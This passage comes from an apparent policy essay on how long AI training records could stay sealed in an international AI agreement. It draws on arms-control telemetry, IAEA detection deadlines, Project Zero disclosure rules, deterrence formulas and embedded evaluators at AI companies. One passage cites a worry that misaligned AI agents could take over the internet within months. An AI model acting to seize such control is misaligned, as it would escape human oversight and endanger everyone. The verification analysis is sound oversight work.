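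The length of the delay is a convention. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, had used 45 days since 2000, and Google's security staff had suggested 60 in 2010. All three periods are judgements about how long a competent company needs to repair its product. The flaw does not become less dangerous during the delay, since attackers may find it independently.

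The deadline seems to have worked. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year was not fixed within the deadline and a short grace period. There is no comparison group without a deadline, so companies may have become faster for other reasons. But a deadline gives companies a clear reason to hurry when whoever reports the flaw enforces it.

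Enforcing the disclosure deadline caused a dispute in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Project Zero introduced a grace period, which gives a company up to 14 more days if it has already scheduled a fix. In 2021 the team also began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the technical details, so that users could install the fix first.

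In 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, about a week after reporting a flaw, which company and product were affected and when the deadline would expire, but kept the technical details secret. An AI developer could similarly announce the date of a training run and the number of chips used immediately, and keep its methods sealed.

The software deadline works because the maker can fix the flaw before it is published. An AI developer can do the same for some weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but no fix will stop rivals from wanting a training technique. A security researcher also has more leverage than an inspector, because the researcher already knows the flaw and can publish it without the maker's consent. An inspector usually depends on the developer or its government to release the records.

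### Which lags follow the life of the secret?

The Federal Reserve's delay is the only one in the table that seems clearly longer than the period when disclosure could do harm. The reasons given for the length of the other delays are partly inference, since official texts rarely explain why they set a particular number of days.

| Information | Lag | What the lag mainly follows | How the information ages |
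|---|---|---|---|
| START telemetry | 50, later 65 days after the test | The inspecting side's need for prompt data, plus time to prepare it | Slowly, over a missile's decades in service |
| New START telemetry | About 4 to 18 months | Political compromise and the calendar | Slowly, over a missile's decades in service |
| South African weapons records | Up to about 15 years | No rule | Hardly at all for weapon designs |
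| Discount-window loans | 24 to 27 months | The life of the secret, with a margin | Quickly, once a crisis has passed |
| Investment holdings | 45 days after the quarter ends | Compromise between investors and the public | Over weeks to about a year |
| Software flaws | Usually about 90 days | The time needed for a repair | Danger continues until users install a fix |

Adopting one of the shorter delays would protect AI developers very little. If a training record lost half its value every six months, it would still have 84% of its original value after 45 days and 71% after 90 days.

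Changes to these rules have tended to lengthen the delays. START's deadline grew from 50 to 65 days, New START's discussion period grew from 65 to 120 days, and Project Zero added extra time twice. The missile-treaty changes were easy to make because a joint commission could agree to them without amending the treaty. An AI agreement would need similar flexibility because the speed of AI progress may change a great deal while it is in force. But if AI research accelerates, inspectors will need evidence sooner, so negotiators should make it as easy to shorten a delay as to lengthen it.

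## How late can detection come and still deter violations?

The missile treaties and financial rules mostly set their delays by compromise. The IAEA sets its deadline for detecting missing nuclear material more systematically, basing it on the time a state would need to make bomb parts from that material. The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the disclosure delay in an AI agreement, even if developers want to keep their records sealed for longer.

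### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The glossary then estimates the "conversion time", or how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts.

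| Material | Conversion time | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Inspectors may use longer deadlines where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, presumably because such a state would first have to build hidden plants.

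The deadlines are fairly loose. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the deadline. In every class the deadline is at least as long as the longest conversion time, although the conversion times leave out transport and final assembly. The IAEA thus makes no explicit allowance for the time other governments need to respond. It relies on the risk of early detection to discourage a state from trying, and calls the strength of this deterrent "essentially non-quantifiable". The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times but treats the detection time as an estimate for planning how often to inspect. The earlier edition called it a maximum.

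### The upper limit on lag

An AI agreement should include the time for a response, because detection is of little use if nobody can act on it. Let *B* be the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to gain an advantage that cannot be undone. Inspectors need a time *A* to analyse the records, and governments need a time *R* to respond. A lag *L*, counted from the start of the violation, is then short enough only if

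*L* < *B* − *A* − *R*.

If the lag starts when the training run ends, the length of the run must also be subtracted from the breakout time. With a breakout time of 12 months, a three-month run, two months of analysis and one month to respond, the records would have to be disclosed within six months of the end of the run.

### How soon could a violator break out?

The training run is the easiest part of the breakout time to estimate. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would last about nine months by around 2027. Epoch AI expects growth to stop at that length because longer runs make little economic sense. A developer that waited could start with better chips and methods and finish just as soon.

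Companies choose those lengths, and a violator in a hurry could use more chips to finish sooner. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and more than nine months on 10,000. So an agreement could not use one conversion time for all developers, whereas the IAEA uses one for all states.

A lawful model may also give the violator a head start, much as enriched uranium does. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous ability appears at twice that amount. A developer with a lawful model trained up to the cap could continue training it on 100,000 chips and reach the dangerous ability in only 29 days.

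Before the final training run, companies use computation on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). This work would lengthen a breakout if the violator had to do it in secret, but an agreement that restricted only large runs would let a developer do most of it lawfully beforehand. If negotiators followed the IAEA's pessimistic approach, they would count toward the breakout time only the steps that a violator could not finish in advance.

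#### From a finished model to a decisive lead

A forbidden model alone does not give anyone an irreversible advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long it might take to gain one when two countries agree to pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and learns from both its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

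That time shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips. A violator that starts one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts two years in needs 5.7 months. A rule requiring inspectors to detect violations within ten months would be strict enough at first but too lax a year later.

Similar rivals have even less time. If the follower has the same six-month lag but as much computing power as the leader, a violation that begins with the pause needs only 4.4 months to draw level. If the two are equal in capability too, a violator is ahead from the first day, so the breakout time depends on how big a lead counts as decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is the progress that a full-speed programme would make in the first Δ months after the pause begins. If research capacity grows at a rate γ per month, a secret programme that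 starts in month *d* needs τ months to gain that lead, where

e^(γ*d*) (e^(γτ) − 1) = e^(γΔ) − 1.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, which has diminishing returns, doubles every twelve. A 12-month lead then takes 7.0 months to gain if the violation begins after one year, and 3.9 months if it begins after two. Computing power may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. At that rate, gaining the lead would take 8.2 months after one year and 5.4 months after two. If an agreement also limited the number of chips, the time needed would shrink even more slowly.

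Gan calls the inputs illustrative and takes the follower's lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up may also fall well short of an irreversible advantage. In the same model, a leader that never notices the violation and restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the highest level of capability first. The 12 months are therefore a breakout time only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the violator can use it to attack.

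The AI Futures Project gives a much longer estimate in its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden share could be larger, since *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that about a million of the 20.2 million chips produced (5%) may be untraceable.

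The estimates of 12 months and more than a decade differ largely because Gan assumes the violator uses its whole programme, while the AI Futures Project assumes it uses a small hidden remnant. Sealed training records mainly help catch a developer that cheats on declared chips, since the search for undeclared runs can start before the disclosure lag ends. The shorter estimates are therefore the better guide to how long the lag can be.

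There is no good estimate of breakout time for AI because nobody has observed an AI developer gain an irreversible advantage. By contrast, experts know how long it takes to make bomb parts from plutonium because several countries have done it. Harack and colleagues recommend planning for algorithmic progress fast enough to drastically increase what a given amount of computation can do. If progress is that fast, any breakout time written into a treaty would soon be too long.

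### How long would analysis and a response take?

Inspectors can calculate part of the analysis time. In the earlier example, they re-ran 45 of 1,000 segments, or 4.5% of the training. If the original run took 90 days, re-running those segments would take about 40 days on a trusted cluster with a tenth as many chips, and 405 days on one with a hundredth as many. The re-run on the smaller cluster could use up the whole breakout time by itself. Investigating a failed segment would take longer still, and nobody has the experience with frontier models to estimate how much longer.

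Some checks could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors could finish adding up the hours within days, but they would still need to confirm that the entries were true, perhaps by re-running some of the work.

How quickly a country can respond to a violation depends on what it has to do. A country that paused its own programme but kept its chips running might restart within weeks. One that had to build a new data centre would need much longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites build times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre.

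Governments may also take a long time to agree on a response. Under the IAEA's rules, the director general reports a violation to the agency's board, which calls on the state to correct it and informs the UN Security Council. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in July 2014 and did not leave the treaty until August 2019.

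Governments can act much faster when they see an immediate threat. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, six days after learning about the Soviet missiles there, although no treaty was involved. These famous cases don't show how long governments take to respond on average, but they suggest that an AI agreement should specify the response in advance, because a debate as long as the one over Iran would outlast every breakout time in Gan's model.

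The table applies the limit to Gan's figures, with two months for analysis and the lag counted from the start of the violation.

| Breakout time in Gan's model | Longest lag if a response takes 1 month | Longest lag if it takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, at the start of the pause | 9 months | 6 months |
| 8.6 months, after one year | 5.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 5.7 months, after two years | 2.7 months | None |
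| 4.4 months, at the start, if the follower has equal computing power | 1.4 months | None |

If the response required a data centre that took a year to build, no lag would be short enough in any of these cases.

### Punishment after the fact

Many violations would never lead to a breakout. For example, a company might train a model slightly over the limit to win customers. Detection can come later in such cases, as long as the punishment outweighs what the company gains before it is caught.

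Suppose a violation earns *b* per month until inspectors find it. They open the records after *L* months and find the violation with probability *p*. The penalty is *F*, and the violator discounts the future at a rate *r* per month. The prospect of punishment deters the violation if

*pF*e^(−*rL*) > *bL*.

The right-hand side is what the violator earns before the audit, which grows with delay. The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which shrinks with delay. The exponential factor has the same form as the decay formula for secrets, but here it measures how much less a later punishment matters to the violator. With *b* = 1, *F* = 20 and *r* = 0.02, the longest lag that still deters is about 12.5 months if *p* is 0.8 and 7 months if *p* is 0.4.

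A penalty of 20 means the violator loses 20 months' worth of gains. The next table shows how the limit changes with other penalties and a higher discount rate.

| Penalty, in months of gains | *r* = 0.02, *p* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.02, *p* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 months | 3.7 months | 1.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 20 | 7.0 months | 12.5 months | 5.9 months | 9.8 months |
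| 40 | 12.5 months | 21.0 months | 9.8 months | 15.1 months |

Only the product of *p* and *F* matters, so negotiators could make up for a weak audit with a heavier penalty. In practice, the penalty may be weaker than the audit. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If their reputations are worth only five months of gains, even a good audit has to come within four months.

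The discount rate should include the chance that the agreement collapses before violators are penalized. A 3% monthly chance of collapse plus 2% for ordinary impatience gives the columns for *r* = 0.05. Russia's suspension of New START shows that this danger is real.

The formula is approximate. It discounts the penalty but not the gains, and discounting both would raise the two main limits slightly, to 13.9 and 7.4 months. The formula also leaves out what an undetected violator earns after the audit. But if audits recur every *L* months, a violator earns *bL*/*p* on average before an audit detects the violation, and comparing this with *F* gives the same condition apart from discounting.

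A violator could also try to leave the agreement before the audit. Finke recommends letting states withdraw with four months' notice, the time in which a country could build a data centre to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement. If the disclosure lag were six months, a state could give notice on the day it began a forbidden run and leave two months before the records were due. The agreement would therefore have to require states to open their records from the period of membership even after they withdraw.

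### When the violator becomes too strong to punish

The deterrence formula treats *F* as fixed, but a violation may give the violator the power to avoid the penalty. Other states can't impose sanctions on a country that can disable their banks, and they can't take away a military advantage they can no longer match. Once the violator has that kind of power, *F* is effectively zero, so a larger penalty in the treaty no longer helps.

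The penalty might also weaken gradually. Suppose it starts at 20 and falls in a straight line to zero over a breakout time of 12 months. The longest lag that still deters violations is then 6.5 months instead of 12.5 when *p* is 0.8, and 4.5 months instead of 7 when *p* is 0.4. A lag at these limits would leave no time for analysis or a response.

Gan treats a breakout as a gamble in which the punishment is a renewed race. In the main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. If *q* is the chance that the other side finds out in time, a country prefers to comply when

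2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. This is a surprisingly low figure, and it lies between the "low" and "high" detection probabilities of 20% and 90% that the IAEA used in its sampling plans. But a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a reckless or mistaken rival would want much better odds.

In this model, inspectors make discoveries at a constant average rate until it is too late to act. A disclosure lag shortens the time they have. If a violator needs 12 months and the records stay closed for six, inspectors must make discoveries at twice the rate to have the same chance of success. The countries in Gan's model refuse to pay for monitoring that intensive. They pay only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months, which allows a lag of 5.1 months at the start of the pause, 1.7 months after a year and none after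 two years. These figures depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the required 6.9 months to 3.4.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers a violation does better by racing than by waiting. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused and let the violator go ahead, so even immediate detection would not deter violations. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of the pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

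### When should inspectors look?

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied the timing of inspections as a game between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* distinguishes "playing for time", where the inspector wants to find a violation as early as possible, from games with a "critical time". *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation. It counts a violation as deterred if the potential violator expects to gain less from violating than from complying.

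*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) studies the first kind of game. An inspector can make a fixed number of inspections in a given period, and the loss grows the longer a violation goes undetected. The inspector's best policy is to choose the inspection dates at random.

Suppose there is one inspection during the year and another on the last day. If everyone knows the date of the first, the best choice is the middle of the year, but a violator can start right afterwards and go undetected for six months. The inspector should instead pick the date at random from the first 7.6 months, with probability density 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years since the start of the year. A violation then goes undetected for at most 4.4 months on average, whenever it starts.

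*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends the single-inspection game to inspections that can miss violations or raise false alarms. If the inspection misses one violation in five and never raises a false alarm, the average in this example rises from 4.4 to 5.4 months.

Randomness helps only while the violator doesn't know whether the inspection has happened. A violator who saw the inspectors leave could start then and would have 7.6 months on average, longer than with the fixed date. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises an older game in which the violator counts the visits and the inspector can catch a violation only if present when it happens. If there is one inspection for two periods, and the violator has as much to lose as to gain, the inspector should use it in the first period only a third of the time, because using it early leaves the violator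 free to cheat in the second.

Sealed training records would remove this problem. A random draw in December can select a training segment from any week of the year, so a developer gains nothing by waiting for inspectors to finish a visit. But random selection can't make up for a long lag, which delays the detection of every violation.

A policy that minimises the average detection time can also fail completely against a violation with a critical time. In the same example, the inspector never visits between 7.6 months and the last day of the year. A violator who needed three months could start in month eight and be certain to finish before the next visit. For such violations, inspectors should maximise the chance of detection within the critical time instead of minimising the average detection time.

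*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) allows for both missed violations and false alarms, and finds some equilibria in which the inspected side always complies and others in which it always cheats. Timely inspections can therefore prevent violations as well as shorten them. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector can induce compliance by announcing the inspection procedure in advance. For AI, this would mean publishing the lag and the chance that inspectors will re-run any given segment, while keeping the selection itself random. Avenhaus shows elsewhere that the best inspection dates depend heavily on a model's assumptions, so the general lessons are more reliable than any exact schedule.

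### Violations that can and cannot be undone

The right limit on detection delay depends on what the violator would keep after being caught. A company that trained an over-limit model and sold access to it could withdraw the model, delete the weights and repay its profits. The harm then grows roughly with the time the model was in use, so the deterrence formula applies and a lag of several months may be acceptable. The breakout limit applies when the violator would keep a decisive military lead, or when the model has already helped someone build a weapon.

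Withdrawing a model rarely removes everything the developer gained from it. Inspectors can watch a developer delete weights from one data centre but can't easily prove that no copy exists elsewhere. The staff will also remember what they learned, and the developer may already have used the model's outputs to train a smaller, lawful one. The penalty should therefore cover these lasting gains as well as the monthly profits.

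A reversible violation can become irreversible. The owner can withdraw a model while its weights stay in one guarded data centre, but nobody can once people have downloaded them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can monitor everything the model does there. Applying this to the largest models until their audits were complete would keep more violations reversible during the lag. It would also stop developers from releasing those weights in the meantime, a real drawback for companies that publish their models for download. It would not prevent harm from a model that its owner used inside the data centre, for instance to speed up its own AI research.

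## Is there a delay that protects secrets and still deters violations?

A training record should stay sealed until it has lost most of its value to a rival, but inspectors must open it while other states can still respond to a violation. Let *H* be the half-life of the record's value, and ρ the share of its original value that the developer is willing to expose. Combining the decay model with the breakout limit, a workable lag *L* satisfies

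*H* log₂(1/ρ) ≤ *L* < *B* − *A* − *R*,

where *B* is the breakout time, *A* the time for analysis and *R* the time for a response. Nothing guarantees that such a lag exists.

### An illustrative range

In a hypothetical case, a record loses half its value every six months, and its owner will accept disclosure once 25% of the original value remains. That takes two half-lives, so the minimum lag is 12 months. If a violator needs 18 months to break out, and analysis and response together take four months, the maximum lag is 14 months, so negotiators could agree on 13.

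Small changes in these assumptions can leave no workable lag. After 14 months, the longest workable lag, 20% of the value remains, which is too much for a developer that insists on exposing less. A developer willing to expose only 10%, for example, would need a lag of about 20 months. The assumed breakout time is also longer than Gan's estimates for a violation at the start of a pause, which are 12 months or less. With a breakout time of 12 months, inspectors would have to open the records within eight months, when the records would still have 40% of their value.

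The example also assumes that both periods start on the same day. A violator's breakout begins with the training run, but a visible technique may keep its full value until the product's release. If a developer releases a model five months after training starts, the records must stay closed for 17 months from the start of training, three months past the limit.

For violations that can be undone, the upper limit on the delay depends instead on the prospect of punishment. In the earlier example with a good audit and a penalty worth 20 months of gains, that limit was 12.5 months, so a 12-month delay would fall just within it.

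### What faster progress does to the range

If progress doubles in speed, the half-life falls to three months and the minimum lag to six months. The breakout time falls to nine months, but analysis and response still take four months. The maximum lag is therefore five months, which is less than the minimum, so no lag works. The table shows the same calculation at other speeds.

| Speed of progress | Minimum lag | Maximum lag | Width of the range |
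|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| As in the example | 12 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 9.2 months | 9.8 months | Under 1 month |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 8 months | None |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 5 months | None |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 2 months | None |

If the example described 2024 and most of 2025, the range might no longer exist. METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since then. Brinsa notes that this was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The estimate also covers only one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and shelf lives and breakout times may not change in the same proportion.

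Secrets might fade more slowly than the table assumes. Suppose supersession and discovery contribute equally to the six-month half-life, and faster research doubles only the rate of supersession. The half-life then falls to four months and the minimum lag to eight, which worsens the conflict. Breakout times might also shrink by less than half, because a violator still needs chips. With a breakout time of 12 months, the maximum lag would be eight months, equal to the minimum.

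AI could speed up the analysis, but governments would still have to agree on a response. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. If analysis and response each take two months and AI halves the time for analysis, the maximum lag at double speed rises from five months to six, which only equals the minimum.

Slower progress has the opposite effect, so an agreement that slowed AI development would also make its own audits easier to schedule. But the growth in chips that shortens breakout times in Gan's model would offset some of this benefit.

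### Coarse facts at once, details later

An agreement can give inspectors something to work with before the sealed records open. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what a company could disclose even before a large training run begins. The paper builds on commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and promised to share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight kinds of information:

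- the expected start and end dates of training
- the expected amount of computation
- a description of the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences
- the expected capabilities and risks of the model
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the data centre
- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

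Belfield expects companies to have little objection to naming the testers, since they usually do so after training. A company could state publicly whether its security met its commitments, and tell only its government which measures it used. Belfield sees substantial benefits in publishing details about dates, computation and data, but leaves open whether these benefits outweigh the commercial cost, since competitors could use the details to estimate release dates and costs.

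Inspectors can check several of these facts against one another. Suppose a developer announces a 60-day run on 50,000 chips that will use 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips could perform about 10²⁶ in that time, twice the declared amount. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as frequent breakdowns, but inspectors would know a year in advance which record to examine most closely.

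Belfield's division between the public and trusted actors works less well between rival countries. A home government has reasons to protect its companies' secrets from foreigners, but a treaty inspector may report to a foreign government. The coarse facts are therefore the easiest part of Belfield's proposal to adapt to a treaty.

Developers can also publish totals from detailed private records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the type of work, user, model and data for all its computation, but disclose only how much computation goes to each broad purpose. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computation normally and 20% under a slowdown. They argue that determined cheaters could defeat the basic scheme, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Companies could seal the full log for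 a later audit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computation. It also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Such figures need little or no delay because they reveal little about the company's methods. For the same reason, they can't show whether a particular training run followed the rules.

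#### A separate lag for each kind of detail

If the whole record opens on one date, that date has to be late enough to protect the secret that keeps its value longest. If a developer is willing to disclose each detail once 25% of its value remains, a detail with a half-life of two months can be disclosed after four months, one with a half-life of six months after a year, and one with a half-life of two years after four years. The first two delays are within the example's 14-month maximum. For the third detail, inspectors would have to rely on a trusted computer that outputs only a verdict.

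The table gives one possible schedule. The dates are illustrative and run from the end of training.

| Detail | When inspectors learn it | When the public learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, number of chips, total computation | Before or during training | Before or during training |
| Size of the model and amount of training data | After 4 months | After 12 months |
| Ordinary settings and code | After 12 months | Later, if at all |
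| Lasting insights | Verdict only | Once rivals know them |
| Sources of the data | Verdict only, unless they agree not to help litigants | Once legal claims expire or the parties settle |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | On suspicion of a violation | Once the last affected model leaves service |
| Methods that help people build weapons | Verdict only | After expert review, perhaps never |

An evaluator who had already seen the material could stop a developer from claiming that everything is a lasting insight, without revealing any secret to a rival.

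### Opening the records when rivals catch up

Harack and colleagues' idea is to release training code once openly available models have caught up, so the delay would adjust to the speed of progress without new negotiation. If open models caught up after four months instead of eight, the code would be released four months sooner.

But the rule would give rivals a reason to make their models look better than they are. A follower could train its model for the chosen test and trigger disclosure of the leader's records early. A follower that caught up by distillation could also trigger disclosure while it still knew little about the leader's methods. Hidden tests would help with the first problem, and waiting a few more months after a follower catches up would reduce the damage from the second.

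If no rival has caught up with the leader by the final deadline, the leader could be forced to open its records while they are still very valuable. One compromise would be to require only a check on a trusted computer at the deadline and postpone human inspection until rivals catch up.

Even a method that every leading developer knows may be dangerous to publish. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), algorithmic progress could safely become public because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use it. backslashN doubts this now that Kaplan has disclosed how little computation most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. At the rate used above, about 8,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a million chips are untraceable, as *How to Catch a GPU* suggests, a project of that size would need less than 1% of them.

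Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the most capable ones may have taken more computation. That makes backslashN's conclusion less immediate. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, so the case for showing old methods only to inspectors gets stronger with time, even as the methods become less valuable to competitors.

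### Opening the records early on suspicion

A long default delay weakens deterrence less if inspectors can open suspicious records early. Suspicion might come from a whistleblower, a gap in the chip logs or inconsistencies in the declared figures.

Suppose such signs reveal half of all violations within three months, and opening the records proves 80% of those. Inspectors then catch 40% of violations early, however long the ordinary lag is, which is more than the 32% chance of timely detection that is enough to deter a country in Gan's main example. At double speed, three months plus four for analysis and response is seven months, which is within the nine-month breakout time. Early opening could therefore deter violations even when no fixed lag works. This result depends entirely on the invented figure of one half, and a careful violator would try to leave no signs.

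Honest developers could lose little on average. A record still has 71% of its value after three months. If inspectors opened 5% of honest developers' records at that point and the rest after a year, the average share of value exposed would rise only from 25% to about 27%. But the few developers whose newest methods inspectors saw would face a serious risk.

A state might also invent a suspicion to read its rival's latest work. An agreement could limit each side to a few challenges a year and require a trusted computer to examine the records first. Human inspectors would see them only if the computer found a discrepancy.

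### Inspectors who see at once and publish late

If inspectors watch training as it happens, the delay applies only to everyone else, so it can be as long as secrecy requires without giving a violator more time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such an arrangement in September. Each frontier company would host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

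The speed of AI progress was part of the reason. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and worried that within 6–12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. A training record opened after 12 months might come too late to help prevent that.

Anthropic began the arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic is due to propose by 15 December how governments could support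 the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

#### A pilot at four companies

METR had already tested a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then published a joint report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

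METR examined the companies during a fixed period instead of waiting for them to release a model. A treaty that required the same would cover models that a developer never sold.

Other features of the pilot would not be strict enough for a treaty. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, and a violator would do so. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. A treaty inspector would need access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

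#### The evaluators' own security

Immediate access lets more people learn the secrets while they are still valuable. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules limit what any one person can leak, but they also make it harder for colleagues to check an evaluator's judgement.

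METR (2026) described two security incidents in an August update. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses. An organisation that held current training details from every leading developer would be a much more attractive target. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the developer's equipment and taking away only their conclusions.

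#### Evaluators and rival states

Immediate access solves the timing problem only for people who trust the evaluators. The Chinese government has little reason to accept an American organisation's verdict on an American company. In Amodei's plan, embedding evaluators is a step companies can take by themselves, while coordinating with authoritarian governments is a separate and harder step.

The two could work together if evaluators signed the commitment when the developer sealed its records. A foreign inspector who opened the records a year later would have the evaluators as witnesses to what the developer was doing at the time, as well as a fingerprint, which would make it harder to seal a false record. The foreign government would still have to wait a year for its own proof, so the limit on late detection would still apply to it.

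### Would developers and governments accept a delay?

An equal lag exposes the leader more than the follower. Suppose the leader's record is initially worth 100 to the follower, and the follower's record is worth 20 to the leader. After 12 months, they are worth 25 and 5. The leader would need a lag of about 26 months to reduce its own exposure to 5, far beyond the 14-month maximum. A longer lag for the leader can't make the exchange equal, so the leader would have to get something else from the agreement, such as greater confidence that its rival was complying. Russia objected to exchanging telemetry under New START for much the same reason.

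Export controls make the American position harder. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip restrictions. Any efficiency secrets that Chinese inspectors learned would weaken those restrictions. A follower could also have something to hide if its records showed that it had distilled a rival's model or used smuggled chips.

A leader that is comfortably ahead can take more risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz is otherwise sceptical, and thinks even the standards that Anthropic wants the industry to copy are woefully inadequate. The argument about the American lead is also limited, because the usual estimate of the open-weight gap, two to seven months, is shorter than the 12-month lag in the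 example.

#### Old figures reveal a trend

A rival that regularly receives old figures can extend the trend to the present. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A series of old losses could therefore reveal more about current models than a single old loss would.

A delay hides sudden changes much better than it hides steady progress. Until early 2026, OpenAI's losses fell slowly enough that a rival could have estimated the current loss quite closely from year-old figures. After the decline steepened, the same method would have been wrong by about 0.13 within a year.

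#### Changing an agreed lag

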